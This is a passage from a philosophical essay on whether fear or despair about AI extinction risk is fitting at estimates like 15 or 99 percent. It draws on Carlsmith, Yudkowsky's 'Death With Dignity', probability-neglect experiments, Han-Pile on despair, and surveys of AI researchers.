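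The period a probability covers also matters. Hubinger's figure was over 10 percent within ten years. If a 10 percent risk of extinction recurred every decade, the risk over fifty years would be 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). A parent who believed this would have to give a newborn the same chance of dying in the catastrophe before turning fifty. Over a century the risk would be 65 percent, though it would take more than four centuries to reach Ruth's 99 percent.

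The risk may not stay the same, and Hubinger didn't claim that it would. If most of the danger comes in the first years of superintelligence, people who get through those years might be fairly safe afterwards. Omar's 15 percent already covers a century, so he shouldn't compound it again. Spread evenly, it is only about 1.6 percent per decade.

The expected-loss view has an awkward consequence when probabilities are tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of 8,300 lives. A disaster certain to kill 8,300 people would be among the worst news of the year, but few of us think we ought to feel that way about every one-in-a-million threat to humanity. Perhaps emotion should fall off faster than probability when the chances are tiny. That would be a reason to revise the theory, but it wouldn't give Omar a reason to calm down, because 15 percent isn't tiny.

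### Believing it and feeling it

Many people who hold estimates like Omar's feel very little about them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described his own case in the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He first heard about the risk at a picnic in 2013 and laughed. Later he read the arguments, took them seriously and went to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, but the danger still didn't feel real. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war and body bags when he thought about engineered diseases, but he had almost no picture for AI. Late one night he asked somebody in the institute's kitchen how to imagine an AI killing everyone, and they suggested "whirling knives".

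He says that he was convinced intellectually but still felt that life would go on as normal. At first he took this as a warning that his reasoning might be wrong, which was sensible, since people do get argued into absurd conclusions they never really believe. He still thinks a calm gut feeling can be a useful signal, but he now gives it less weight on this subject because people also feel calm about things that are certain.

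One of Carlsmith's examples is young men going off to war. If asked, they might have said that the trenches would be horrible and that some of their friends would die. They believed it, but among the flags and smiling relatives they didn't feel it. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who points out that the Second World War was abstract in 1935 only in the sense that it hadn't happened yet. His other example is death. Everyone knows that they will die, and a healthy thirty-year-old's cheerfulness is not evidence against it, yet a patient who is shown the scans seems to learn it afresh.

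Carlsmith noticed the same thing in his reactions to AI. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still shocked when they did. In 2023 he read a paper in which 25 artificial characters in a small simulated world organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. A year earlier, though, he would have said that somebody was very likely to build such a thing, so the paper shouldn't have moved him much.

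### The doubling rule

Carlsmith puts this in terms of probabilities. Suppose that in 2023 a woman is 80 percent sure that GPT-6, still years away, will be "scary smart". If she could see a scary smart GPT-6, she would give AI doom a 50 percent chance. If it turned out to be unimpressive, she would say 10 percent. Her credence in 2023 should therefore be 0.8 × 50 percent plus 0.2 × 10 percent, which is 42 percent. But because GPT-6 is so far off, she guesses that she would say only 20 percent even if it were scary smart, which puts her overall credence at 18 percent. When GPT-6 arrives and is as smart as she expected, she jumps to 50. She has learned little that she didn't already expect, so most of the jump is a sign that 18 percent was too low to begin with.

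He thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65 percent. Dividing one by the other gives a risk of about 8 percent if the technology arrives. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than that figure implied. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

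Consistency limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Let *p* be her credence now, and *q* her credence that it will later reach at least 2*p*.

1. If she trusts herself to respond well to evidence, her credence now should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely each is.
2. That average is at least *q* × 2*p*, even if her credence falls to zero in every other case.
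3. So *q* × 2*p* can't be more than *p*, and *q* can't be more than one half.

She should therefore never be more than 50 percent confident that her credence will double, or more than 10 percent confident that it will rise tenfold. Omar can be at most 50 percent confident that he will ever reach 30 percent, and at most about 15 percent confident that he will ever reach Ruth's 99. If he thinks he has an even chance of reaching 60 percent in the next few years, he should be at 30 percent or more today.

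The rule also applies to Ruth, who gives humanity a 1 percent chance of survival. She can give at most a 10 percent chance to ever raising that estimate to 10 percent. Carlsmith asks people who are 99.99 percent sure of catastrophe whether they really have "so little hope of future hope".

A person can still reasonably expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about a passenger in a boat on a river. She is 80 percent sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her. She therefore puts her chance of dying at 8 percent, and she is 80 percent sure that she will soon raise it to 10 percent, because there will probably be no sign. Omar might similarly expect his worry to grow as superintelligence gets closer and then to shrink once people have survived it. But he can't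 consistently expect a jump like the passenger going from 8 to 50 percent when she sees no sign.

Carlsmith concludes that we should worry now, on average, as much as we expect to worry when the much better systems arrive. He treats staying motivated and well as a separate skill. Someone who distrusts their future self could reject his conclusion. A man with a phobia of flying knows that he will think a crash far more likely once he is in his seat, but he shouldn't raise his estimate before boarding to match. Carlsmith agrees that whether to trust one's future self is a judgment call. He mostly trusts his own, who will have seen more, and compares that later self to a soldier who knows what a casualty is, while a journalist may only know the correct number.

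A bigger gap in the argument is that the rule applies to credences, and feelings don't always have to average out in the same way. A woman whose father is ninety can be nearly certain that she will be grieving for him within ten years, but she isn't making a mistake if she doesn't grieve today. Worry is different because it concerns an outcome that is still uncertain, so a person who expects, from what she already knows, to worry a lot later has a reason to worry now. Carlsmith's argument therefore works for worry, which is what he wrote about, but it gives Omar no reason to despair in advance, even if he expects to despair one day.

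### Why a lot of fear doesn't add up to despair

Expected loss may determine how strong an emotion should be, but it can't determine which emotion it should be. A 15 percent chance that everybody will die has the same expected loss as the certain death of 1.2 billion people. Yet news of the certain deaths calls for grief, while news of the 15 percent chance calls for terror and still leaves an 85 percent chance that nobody dies.

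Suppose one man has a 1 percent chance of losing £9,900 and another has a 99 percent chance of losing £100. Each has an expected loss of £99. The first may well be anxious, but he still expects to keep his money. The second will almost certainly lose his £100, and it would be sensible for him to stop thinking about it. Expected loss doesn't capture this difference, which matters for despair on any view that connects despair with how open the outcome is.

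Sorrow also doesn't become despair just by growing stronger. People can be overwhelmed by grief without despairing, and someone who despairs of getting a ladder back from a neighbour may be only slightly sad about it.

The expected-loss argument gives Omar good reason for fear and dread, and perhaps for some sorrow that people have to live under such a threat. It doesn't justify despair about survival, which he still thinks is much more likely than not. On either of Fritz's thresholds, hope remains open to him. Omar could answer that he never cared about the word "despair" and only wanted people to stop telling him to cheer up, in which case the argument supports him.

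### Despairing of institutions

Omar might still insist that "despair" is the right word, and he might be right if he despairs of something other than survival. For example, a mother has a grown-up son who drives home drunk every Friday. The chance of a crash on any one night is small, and she expects him to get home, so she isn't in despair about that. But she has pleaded with him for ten years, and she despairs of his ever stopping. Whether that despair fits depends on how likely he is to stop, although stopping matters because he might crash.

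Someone who gives catastrophe a 15 percent chance could feel the same way about AI companies and the governments that are supposed to restrain them. He wants them to refuse to run a 15 percent risk of killing everyone, and he could think this very unlikely while thinking survival quite likely. Suppose Omar thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the institutions will hold off, and that everyone would be safe if they did. If they go ahead, he thinks there is roughly a 16 percent chance of catastrophe. His overall credence in catastrophe is then 95 percent of 16 percent, or about 15 percent, which is consistent with being 95 percent sure that the institutions will be reckless.

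Omar's despair might now fit as well, by the standards that seemed to favour Ruth's. His evidence might justify believing outright that nobody will stop, and he plainly still wants somebody to. The lottery problem is also less of a difficulty for him. If he has watched the same companies continue after repeated warnings, his position is closer to having a rejection letter than to holding one lottery ticket in a hundred.

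Some of the people Omar despairs of would say they think the risk is 1 percent or less, so they aren't accepting a 15 percent risk. If they are sincere, they are mistaken about a fact and might change their minds, which is less reason for despair than indifference would be. People who give a figure like Omar's and keep building AI can't make this reply, but they could say that a rival would build it anyway and less carefully. If so, the race between companies is a better reason for despair than any one company, and even Coxon was optimistic about coordination between American labs. It would be odd for Omar to despair of "institutions" in general when some of them might be persuaded to change and others not.

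Carlsmith objects to the "bitter and exasperated pessimism about humanity" he finds in some talk of doom. He thinks people can accept most of the same facts and still approach the problem in the spirit of seeing whether they can actually solve it. He points out that danger sometimes brings people together, which shows that people need not despair of institutions but does little to show that such despair is wrong. He also says he remembers the film *Don't Look Up* for how the approaching asteroid fitted into the shallowness that was already there, and that if AI goes the same way, there will be room for the word "shame". Shame, like the mother's despair, is a response to how people behaved, and it could be fitting even if everybody survived by luck.

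### Paying to avoid a shock

There is a less flattering explanation for why Omar's 15 percent might feel like Ruth's 99, which is that feelings don't follow probabilities very closely in the first place. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people are especially insensitive to probability when an outcome arouses strong emotion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, describes their shock experiment. Some participants imagined an experiment with a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others imagined one with a chance of a $20 penalty. Some of them heard that the chance was 1 percent, some that it was 99 percent and some that it was 100 percent. They then stated how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answers for the first two probabilities were these:

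| Outcome to avoid | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Participants said they would pay 18 times as much to avoid the near-certain cash loss as to avoid the unlikely one, but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as an unlikely one. If $10 is a fair price for avoiding a 99 percent chance of a shock, a proportionate price for a 1 percent chance would be about ten cents, but the median participant offered $7. Nobody received a shock or paid anything, so these figures are participants' guesses about what they would do.

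The later evidence is mixed. In a companion experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee had 40 people choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss, and when there was a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found 51 percent for the certain kiss and 47 percent for the unlikely one, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's replication database entry for the original paper, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists this as the paper's only replication and classes it as a failure. This seriously weakens the theory, but the replication tested kisses, so the shock result could still be right.

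Other experiments with shocks have had conflicting results. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) found that people demanded the same payment to face a 1 percent chance of a painful shock as a 100 percent chance. But in *A shocking experiment*, people made a series of choices between lotteries over real shocks, and they weighted probabilities much as people had in earlier studies of losing money. People may pay more attention to probabilities when they compare several than when they see only one. That can't fully explain the difference, since Sunstein cites studies in which people considered several low risks together and still hardly distinguished between them.

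People may neglect probabilities because some outcomes are hard to quantify, rather than because of emotion. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, point out that $20 is easy to multiply by a probability, whereas an electric shock has no obvious number to multiply. If that is why people neglect the odds, they should neglect them at least as much for extinction, because hardly anyone knows how to put a number on it except by counting deaths.

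Prices are also only indirect evidence about feelings. Sunstein describes two experiments that measured feelings more directly, both from *Risk as Feelings*, a review by Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001). In one, people waited through a countdown for a possible shock. Their physical arousal depended on how strong the shock would be, but not on how likely it was. In the other, people said how much they would pay for risky investments and how worried they were about them. Their worry barely changed with the probability of a loss, even though they understood the odds and took them into account when deciding what to pay.

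### Feeling the same at 15 percent as at 99

A twenty-dollar fine is very different from human extinction, and nobody has tested Omar and Ruth. But if their feelings work anything like those in the countdown experiment, Omar can't take the strength of his dread as a sign that 15 percent is practically as bad as 99, because he might have felt much the same at 3 percent.

He isn't necessarily feeling too much. When two people react alike to very different odds, at least one of them is probably out of proportion, but it could be Ruth, who may be feeling far too little. Perhaps both are near the limit of what anyone can feel. The expected-loss view requires her dread to be 6.6 times his, and it isn't clear that a person can feel that much.

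Anger can also distort how large a danger seems. Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues in which people felt much more threatened by nuclear waste, which provokes outrage, than by an identical risk from radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into houses. Outrage made almost as much difference as multiplying the risk by four thousand. If Omar is furious with the companies, some of his apparent dread about extinction may be a judgment of them. That judgment could be entirely fair, but like the despair of the drunk driver's mother, it shouldn't be counted as a response to the probability of disaster.

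The experiments also cast doubt on part of Carlsmith's advice. He suggests that we ask how frightened we would be if the superintelligent machine were in front of us. But vividly picturing a disaster seems to stop people from attending to its probability, so someone who imagines the machine clearly enough may be terrified whether the risk is 5 percent or 50. The fear shows that the danger has become real to him, which is what Carlsmith wanted, but it's a poor guide to the probability he should assign.

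Omar can make a comparison that the participants in the shock experiment never got to make. He can imagine hearing from someone he trusts that the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent. If he thinks the news would devastate him, his feelings do distinguish between his position and Ruth's, however bad he feels now. If he thinks it would change nothing, his feelings are probably a response to the thought of everyone dying and depend very little on the 15 percent chance.

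## The view that despair is a mistake even at 99 percent

Suppose Ruth is right about the odds, and her dread is a response to them and not just to a vivid picture of everyone dying. Plenty of people would still tell her not to despair. Some would say that a 1 percent chance of survival is worth working for, and that people in despair stop working. This argument could succeed even if 99 percent is exactly right. Others would say that people in despair judge their own prospects badly, so she has probably got something wrong. That is a reason to doubt the figure, or at least the conclusions she draws from it.

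### Dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a post announcing the institute's new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He thought the chance of survival was so small that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Since people find it hard to keep working toward such an unlikely goal, he suggested that they stop aiming at survival and try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

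Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reads Yudkowsky's post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, that we should maximise the log odds of survival, and that thinking in terms of dignity is the way to do it. So people earn dignity by making survival even slightly more likely, not by calmly accepting death. For example, Yudkowsky thinks it would be more dignified if researchers warned a company about its AI and the managers found reasonable-sounding excuses to go ahead than if nobody had noticed the danger.

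The post's April Fool's Day date caused some confusion. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is a joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" He then calls it a preview of what he might have to say later, and tells the reader to decide what to believe by working out what is true. Someone who had cleared the explanation with Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote that only the title and that last answer were jokes. Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say nearly everything in the post at other times of the year.

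A person who can't reach her goal can feel better by changing either the goal or her beliefs about it. But somebody who talks herself into thinking that survival is likely will predict badly and make poor decisions. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short summary of the post, recommends changing the goal from survival to dignity as the less damaging option. People can nearly always gain some dignity because it can increase by small amounts, unlike survival, which is all or nothing.

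Yudkowsky especially criticizes people who reason that everyone is dead unless their own scheme works, so they may as well assume it will. He says they never stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes four, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.16 percent chance of being real.

The post is therefore an odd one to quote to someone in despair. Yudkowsky objects to giving up work and to self-deception, but he also tells his readers not to set their hearts on surviving, which in Kwong's terms means doing without hopefulness.

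### What one bit is worth

If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, log odds are measured in bits, and doubling the odds always adds one bit.

Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent just over doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98, which adds about one bit. Going from 50 to 67 percent also adds about one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to about 2:1. But the first improvement adds 1 percentage point and the second adds 17. The last column of the table uses the current population of 8.3 billion.

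| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Ruth) | 2% | 1 | about 80 million |
| 50% | 67% | 17 | about 1.4 billion |
| 85% (Omar) | 92% | 7 | about 570 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | about 40 million |

Counting progress in bits is good for morale. Suppose that seven projects would each double humanity's odds of survival, adding one bit. Starting from Ruth's 1 percent, they would together raise the chance of survival to 56 percent. The first project to finish would raise it by one point and the last by 17, although they contribute equally and the order doesn't affect the result. Somebody on the first project who felt useless would be making a mistake, which counting in bits corrects.

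But bits can be a badly misleading measure of value. Suppose asteroids are heading for two planets of 8 billion people each, and a single rocket can help only one planet. It would raise the first planet's chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent, or the second's from 50 to 67 percent. The two gains are almost equal in bits, but sending the rocket to the second planet saves 17 times as many people on average.

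Counting bits can even turn people against a plan that would help. Suppose Ruth can leave the chance of survival at 1 percent or try something risky that is equally likely to raise it to 5 percent or lower it to 0.1 percent. The risky plan more than doubles the overall chance, to 2.55 percent. But it lowers the average log odds from −6.6 to −7.1, so Ruth would refuse it if she cared about dignity for its own sake. If someone else had already tried the plan, she would also have a reason not to find out how it went, because her log odds would be −5.3 before she looked and −7.1 on average afterwards. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who thinks that dignity consists largely in facing the truth.

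In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky compared the idea to a gambler who won't stake everything on one good bet because there will be more good bets later. In the long run, he wrote, people should play for the probability itself. The comparison is fair if the seven projects are still to come, because leaving the chance at 1 percent now then leads to 56 percent in the end, while the risky plan leads to 49 percent on average. But a person who expected seven more doublings wouldn't put survival at 1 percent today, by the same averaging rule that Carlsmith applied to people who expect to become more worried, so Ruth can at most think that the doublings might come.

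Yudkowsky seems to decide how hard to work by percentage points rather than bits. He wrote that he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked about 50 percent likely, because effort made the most difference then, and that he now tries a little less hard. This isn't hypocritical, because on his account dignity keeps people motivated, while their goal is to add percentage points to the chance of survival. But it means Ruth can't use the bits to persuade herself that a 2 percent chance would be much to celebrate.

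### Playing to your outs

Ladish, who works on AI risk, accepted Yudkowsky's aim but disliked the name "dying with dignity". When he searched for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, and he took it to ordinarily mean accepting death without fighting it. Other readers reacted similarly, including one who called the attitude "tantamount to giving up", but another said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Ladish also reports that a leading alignment researcher lost some motivation from hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail.

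His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind should ask which cards, called "outs", could still win her the game, and play so that she can use one if it turns up. Trying to limit the damage instead usually just means losing more slowly. If she has forty cards left and only one of them is an out, she will lose 39 times in 40, and she needn't pretend otherwise. She can still play carefully and with interest until the game ends.

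Ladish says this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, in a different mood. Ladish thinks people can face grim probabilities and keep hoping, and he no longer lets his own mood depend on how grim things are. He also repeats the warning about comfortable assumptions, because a card player who needs to draw a Lightning Bolt must have one in the deck.

Several people pointed out a serious weakness in the analogy in reply. A card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways to survive superintelligence. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. One possible out is that the situation isn't as bad as it looks, and in that case desperate moves are worse than ordinary sensible ones, just as a card player who gives up all her defences to prepare for one winning card does worse if her opponent was bluffing. Another critic expected that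 a hundred people each playing to their own outs would get in each other's way.

Ladish's defence is that most of the work may be looking for outs, and he said in 2022 that he didn't know of any. Without a known out, "play to your outs" comes fairly close to "do useful research and stay alert". That is good advice, but it won't do much for a person who despairs because she can't see a way through, beyond giving her something to do.

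### Asking whether it is too late

A more useful question, taken up in the early 2026 series *Have we already lost?*, is whether people working on AI safety have passed a point after which doom is both likely and effectively outside their control. Its author had become more pessimistic since 2024 for several reasons, set out in the second part. AI companies had weakened their voluntary promises to stop if their systems became dangerous. Progress was fast enough that the author couldn't rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. The most ambitious research programmes hadn't produced major results, and the American government was openly hostile to AI safety and had antagonised the allies whose cooperation it would need.

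The third part of *Have we already lost?* still answers no, and some of its reasons are very ordinary. Hardly anybody building AI wants to die, and the American public distrusts the technology, though mostly because of jobs and electricity. Government institutes and company safety teams had survived a good deal of turmoil. As of early 2026, improvised alignment methods still worked in more capable models than some people had expected. Concrete examples had also made it easier to get people to take the danger seriously. A weaker reason is the author's view that European governments have become more likely to act against the United States if they have to. The author cites the troops they sent to Greenland, but a commenter pointed out that there were only about 200.

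Ruth could agree with every item and stay at 99 percent, because none of them gives a probability of survival. The author has argued that people still have some control over the outcome, which can be true even if the outcome is very likely to be bad. A goalkeeper facing a penalty will probably let it in, but what he does still affects whether it goes in. So if Ruth despairs partly because she thinks nothing anyone does now can matter, the series gives her some reason to drop that part of her despair.

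MIRI's own history also gives this view a little support. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), published less than two years after Yudkowsky's post, the institute still expected people to lose control of AI and die. But it also reported "a glimmer of hope", because the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers much more willing to discuss extinction. Yudkowsky had written that if an unexpected opening came, the people who had kept working would be the ones in a position to use it. Such an opening seems to have come, but discussion falls well short of a treaty, and nobody can say yet whether it changed the odds.

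### Despair as a vice

The argument about judgment comes from philosophers who weren't thinking about AI. In *Is Hope a Secular Virtue?*, Han-Pile and Stern (2024) treat hope as a virtue between two vices, unwarranted optimism and despair. Han-Pile restates their case against despair in *Guises of Despair*. A despairing person wants something she thinks she can't get, and this conflict paralyses her and keeps her from flourishing. Her desire also leads her to overlook or distort evidence about her chances, so she misses opportunities. A man who is sure he will never work again might throw away an invitation to an interview because he takes it for another rejection.

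An essay in the New Statesman (2022) takes a similar view of hope. It says people can be too hopeful, by inflating the odds, or too hopeless, by playing down chances that may be worth taking, and that hoping well requires being realistic about probabilities. It also counts refusing to give up on a possibility so remote that it should be disregarded as excessive hope. This view doesn't imply that giving up is always a vice, so a reader who accepts it still has to decide whether one chance in a hundred is too remote.

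*Is Hope a Virtue*, in the Dublin Review of Books, illustrates the dispute with two prisoners who each think they have a one in three chance of escaping. One thinks this makes escape a real possibility, while the other thinks it makes failure almost certain. According to the review, Han-Pile and Stern attribute the difference to what each man focuses on, and the hopeful man focuses on the reasons his chance is as high as one in three.

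The second prisoner is plainly mistaken, because a two in three chance of failure isn't almost certain failure. But if Ruth thinks "almost certain failure", the description is accurate. A phrase that distorts a one in three chance of success may fairly summarize a one in a hundred chance, so the example counts against Omar's despair much more than hers.

### "Most often" and "always"

Han-Pile saw that the earlier account might have ignored warranted despair, the kind a person could reach by using her judgment properly. In her 2025 paper, she distinguishes two versions of the claim that despairing people misjudge probabilities. She thinks it is uncontroversial that they *most often* do, but she defends the stronger claim that they *always* misuse the abilities needed to form beliefs well. Ruth could accept the weaker claim and still hope to be an exception, but she couldn't if she accepted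 the stronger one.

The first possible counterexample is the mother in Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, who sees no future for her family in a ruined world and leaves during the night to die. Han-Pile and Stern thought that the question of whether she judges her situation correctly doesn't arise, because she doesn't despair. She hopes for death as better than what she otherwise expects, and this hope gives her the strength to go. This is a strange way to resolve the case, since people can hope for one thing and despair of another, and the mother could easily hope for death *because* she despairs of her family's survival. If acting with a purpose showed that a person wasn't in despair, it would be true by definition that despairing people never act. Han-Pile does say that it would be risky to conclude from this one case that nobody is ever right to despair.

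She then looks for distorted judgment in three writers' accounts of despair. Oscar Wilde thought his lover perfect before prison and a monster during it. His biographers suggest that the lover was neither, so Wilde seems to have seen him no more clearly in despair than in love. The hero of Jack London's *Martin Eden*, a sailor who becomes a famous author, finds that success and respectable society are hollow. Han-Pile thinks that he is right about much of that society but may go wrong in concluding that nothing else could be worth having either. Someone who despaired of humanity's future and decided that dinner with friends was therefore pointless would be reasoning in a similar way.

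Jean Améry is the hardest case for her view. He was an Austrian Jew whom the Gestapo tortured in Belgium, and he survived Auschwitz. He wanted the criminals to face the moral truth of what they had done, and in a sense he wanted the past undone, which he knew was impossible. He also thought he had a duty to keep his resentment, because the forgiveness that people urged on him was too easy. If he was right, a person may sometimes have to endure despair for the sake of what is right, however bad it is for him.

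Han-Pile answers with Primo Levi, another survivor of Auschwitz, who hadn't forgiven his enemies either but preferred to leave their punishment to the courts. Améry therefore wasn't forced to choose between despair and giving up on justice. She grants that someone could still be in a situation with no other option. Levi could seek the imperfect justice that institutions could provide. Yudkowsky's dignity is an attempt to give Ruth a similarly imperfect goal, but partial justice is still worth something to a person who wanted justice, and it is much less clear what partial survival would be.

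Améry also wrote and argued for many years, so despair didn't paralyse him. Han-Pile therefore weakens the original claim to say that despair severely impairs people's agency by making them unable to act successfully towards the thing they despair of. As evidence, she says that Améry wanted a new home, a new mother tongue and a Jewish identity that he hadn't grown up with, believed that he couldn't have them, and failed to get them. But hardly anybody acquires a second mother tongue in adulthood, whether or not they despair of it, so he may have failed only because he had set himself impossible tasks.

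Améry repeatedly asked himself whether he was seeing clearly, and Han-Pile notices that he kept treating this as a choice between being mentally ill and describing reality accurately. He could have been both. She takes his failure to see this as a sign that he was less lucid than he believed, though she admits that none of her examples is conclusive. But if a man can be ill and accurate at once, he can also be in despair and accurate at once, even if he argues poorly that he is seeing clearly.

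### Where warranted despair is left

At the end of the paper, Han-Pile outlines a more general argument. In all three cases, despair shrank what she calls existential possibilities, those a person could take up as her own and act on. Despair seems to close off any meaningful future, so the person is stuck in the present, like Wilde, or the past, like Améry. If despair always has this tendency, a despairing person is bound to miss ways out that someone else in her situation might notice. Han-Pile says that establishing this would take more work, so although she hasn't found a case of justified despair, she hasn't shown that there can't be one. She also accepts that if despair were ever an appropriate response to a situation the person had judged well, it couldn't be one of the two vices on either side of hope.

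The general argument is fairly convincing about what despair does to people once they have it, but less convincing about how they came to despair. Suppose that in January a doctor tells a patient that 99 of every 100 people with her illness die of it within a year. She confirms the figure with another doctor and despairs. It isn't obvious which of her abilities she has misused. She may well misuse them in March, when somebody mentions a new drug trial and she doesn't bother to ask about it, but that would be a mistake about the trial and wouldn't show that she was wrong to despair in January.

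Han-Pile also allows in a footnote that people in despair may occasionally turn out to be right through luck, although they didn't reach their conclusion properly. But an emotion that is correct by luck still fits. So even if "always" is true, it follows only that despair is never well founded, not that it never fits. Ruth might have the right feeling for bad reasons, like somebody who fears a poisonous mushroom because of its colour.

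The view that despair is always a mistake has some force if Ruth's despair consists in treating a 1 percent chance as zero, because she has then misjudged the odds by her own estimate. The error is only one percentage point, but it is infinite in log odds, since doubling zero any number of times still gives zero. This kind of error would also stop her from reading about the drug trial.

### Hoping against the odds

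If Ruth could rationally hope at 1 percent, would that show that her despair is a mistake? The philosopher Roe Fremstedal has written about "hope against hope", which is hope for something both highly unlikely and highly valuable. Fremstedal, in *Rational Hope Against Hope?*, considers an example that Meirav took from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Two prisoners, Andy and Red, want to escape equally badly and think it equally unlikely. Andy hopes and Red despairs. (Andy does get out, but that was up to the scriptwriter, and it doesn't prove that Red had misread the odds.)

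Fremstedal suggests that Red could be someone who believes only what the evidence supports, while Andy also lets practical reasons count. In cases like theirs, following only the evidence seems to favour despair, but Fremstedal thinks that rule is too strict. William James imagined a climber who can get home only by leaping across a chasm and is much more likely to make it if he believes he can. James thought cooperation works similarly, because people often have to trust each other before they have proof that the trust is deserved.

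That could matter for AI. A treaty to stop a race would need governments to start by trusting each other somewhat more than the evidence strictly justified, and it would fail if they all thought it hopeless. But Fremstedal points out that hoping for immortality doesn't make it more likely. Similarly, Ruth's private hopes can affect whether a superintelligent machine is aligned only through what she does.

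For Fremstedal, hope is rational only if the person is justified in thinking the outcome possible and has good reason to want it more than whatever conflicts with it. Hoping must also be no worse than alternatives such as despair, and it counts in favour of hoping if hope does her good or makes the outcome more likely. Ruth can probably meet these conditions. A 1 percent chance is still a possibility, survival is worth wanting, and hope might get her to the office. Fremstedal also gives her a reason to be careful. Jeff Jordan, writing about religion, has argued that people who act as if something were true tend to end up believing it. Ruth could start hoping for practical reasons and find after a year that her estimate of the chance of survival had risen from 1 percent to 10 without any new evidence. Yudkowsky's inventors probably arrived at their clever schemes in a similar way.

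But some of these reasons for hope, like the rich stranger's ten thousand pounds, show only that hope would be worth having, as the football fan's was. If hope and despair can't both fit the same outcome, then showing that hope *fits* at 1 percent would show that despair doesn't. Showing that hope is good for Ruth is not enough, because she could have every reason to be like Andy and still be unable to tell Red what he has got wrong.

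### Despairing and going to work

The argument about work has the same gap. If despair makes people stop working and millions die as a result, Ruth has an excellent reason to get rid of her despair, but she doesn't yet have a reason to think it is incorrect.

The argument does succeed against one kind of despair. If Ruth thinks that nothing people do can make a difference, she might be wrong even if 99 percent is right. Suppose that she and ten thousand colleagues could together double the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent. Each person's equal share would be about 8,000 expected lives saved, which is more than most careers save. Despairing of being any use would then be a big mistake. She could accept this and still despair of survival, because the chance of catastrophe would be 98 percent even after everyone had done their best.

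In a 1985 interview, which Han-Pile quotes in a footnote, Levi said that even somebody certain the world was heading for destruction would do a good and moral thing by behaving as though there were still hope. He was talking about how to behave, and people can often act as though there were hope without feeling any. A nurse may despair of a patient's recovery and still turn him properly every two hours, partly because it will make him more comfortable and partly because she has been wrong before.

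Ruth's work is harder than that, since alignment research takes imagination, and a person who sees no future may not think of much to try. So the shrinking of possibilities that Han-Pile describes is a real danger to her. But the danger varies with the person and the job, and Ruth can reduce it without cheering up. A more hopeful colleague can choose which ideas to test, and Ruth can test them, since she is probably better at finding out why they won't work.

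## Whether disagreement among experts should temper despair

Ruth and Omar have read most of the same papers, and each thinks the other is sensible, but they can't both have judged the evidence well. If Ruth takes Omar seriously, perhaps she should be less sure of catastrophe, and perhaps she should then despair less or not at all. But either of them might be an outlier, so it is worth first finding out what other informed people think.

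### How far apart the experts are

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round of the longest-running survey of AI researchers, which began in 2016. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about one in ten replied. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent.

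A quarter of the researchers surveyed said 1 percent or less, and about a quarter said 25 percent or more. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that some answered as high as 100 percent. Omar is therefore near the middle of the profession, while Ruth is at the edge, along with some others. The median had been 5 percent in the 2023 round, so anyone who adopted the typical researcher's view would have doubled their estimate in little more than a year.

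Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, are much less worried than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Irish Times reports that the superforecasters' median estimates were a 2.1 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance that it would kill everyone. The AI specialists put the chance of extinction at about 3 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

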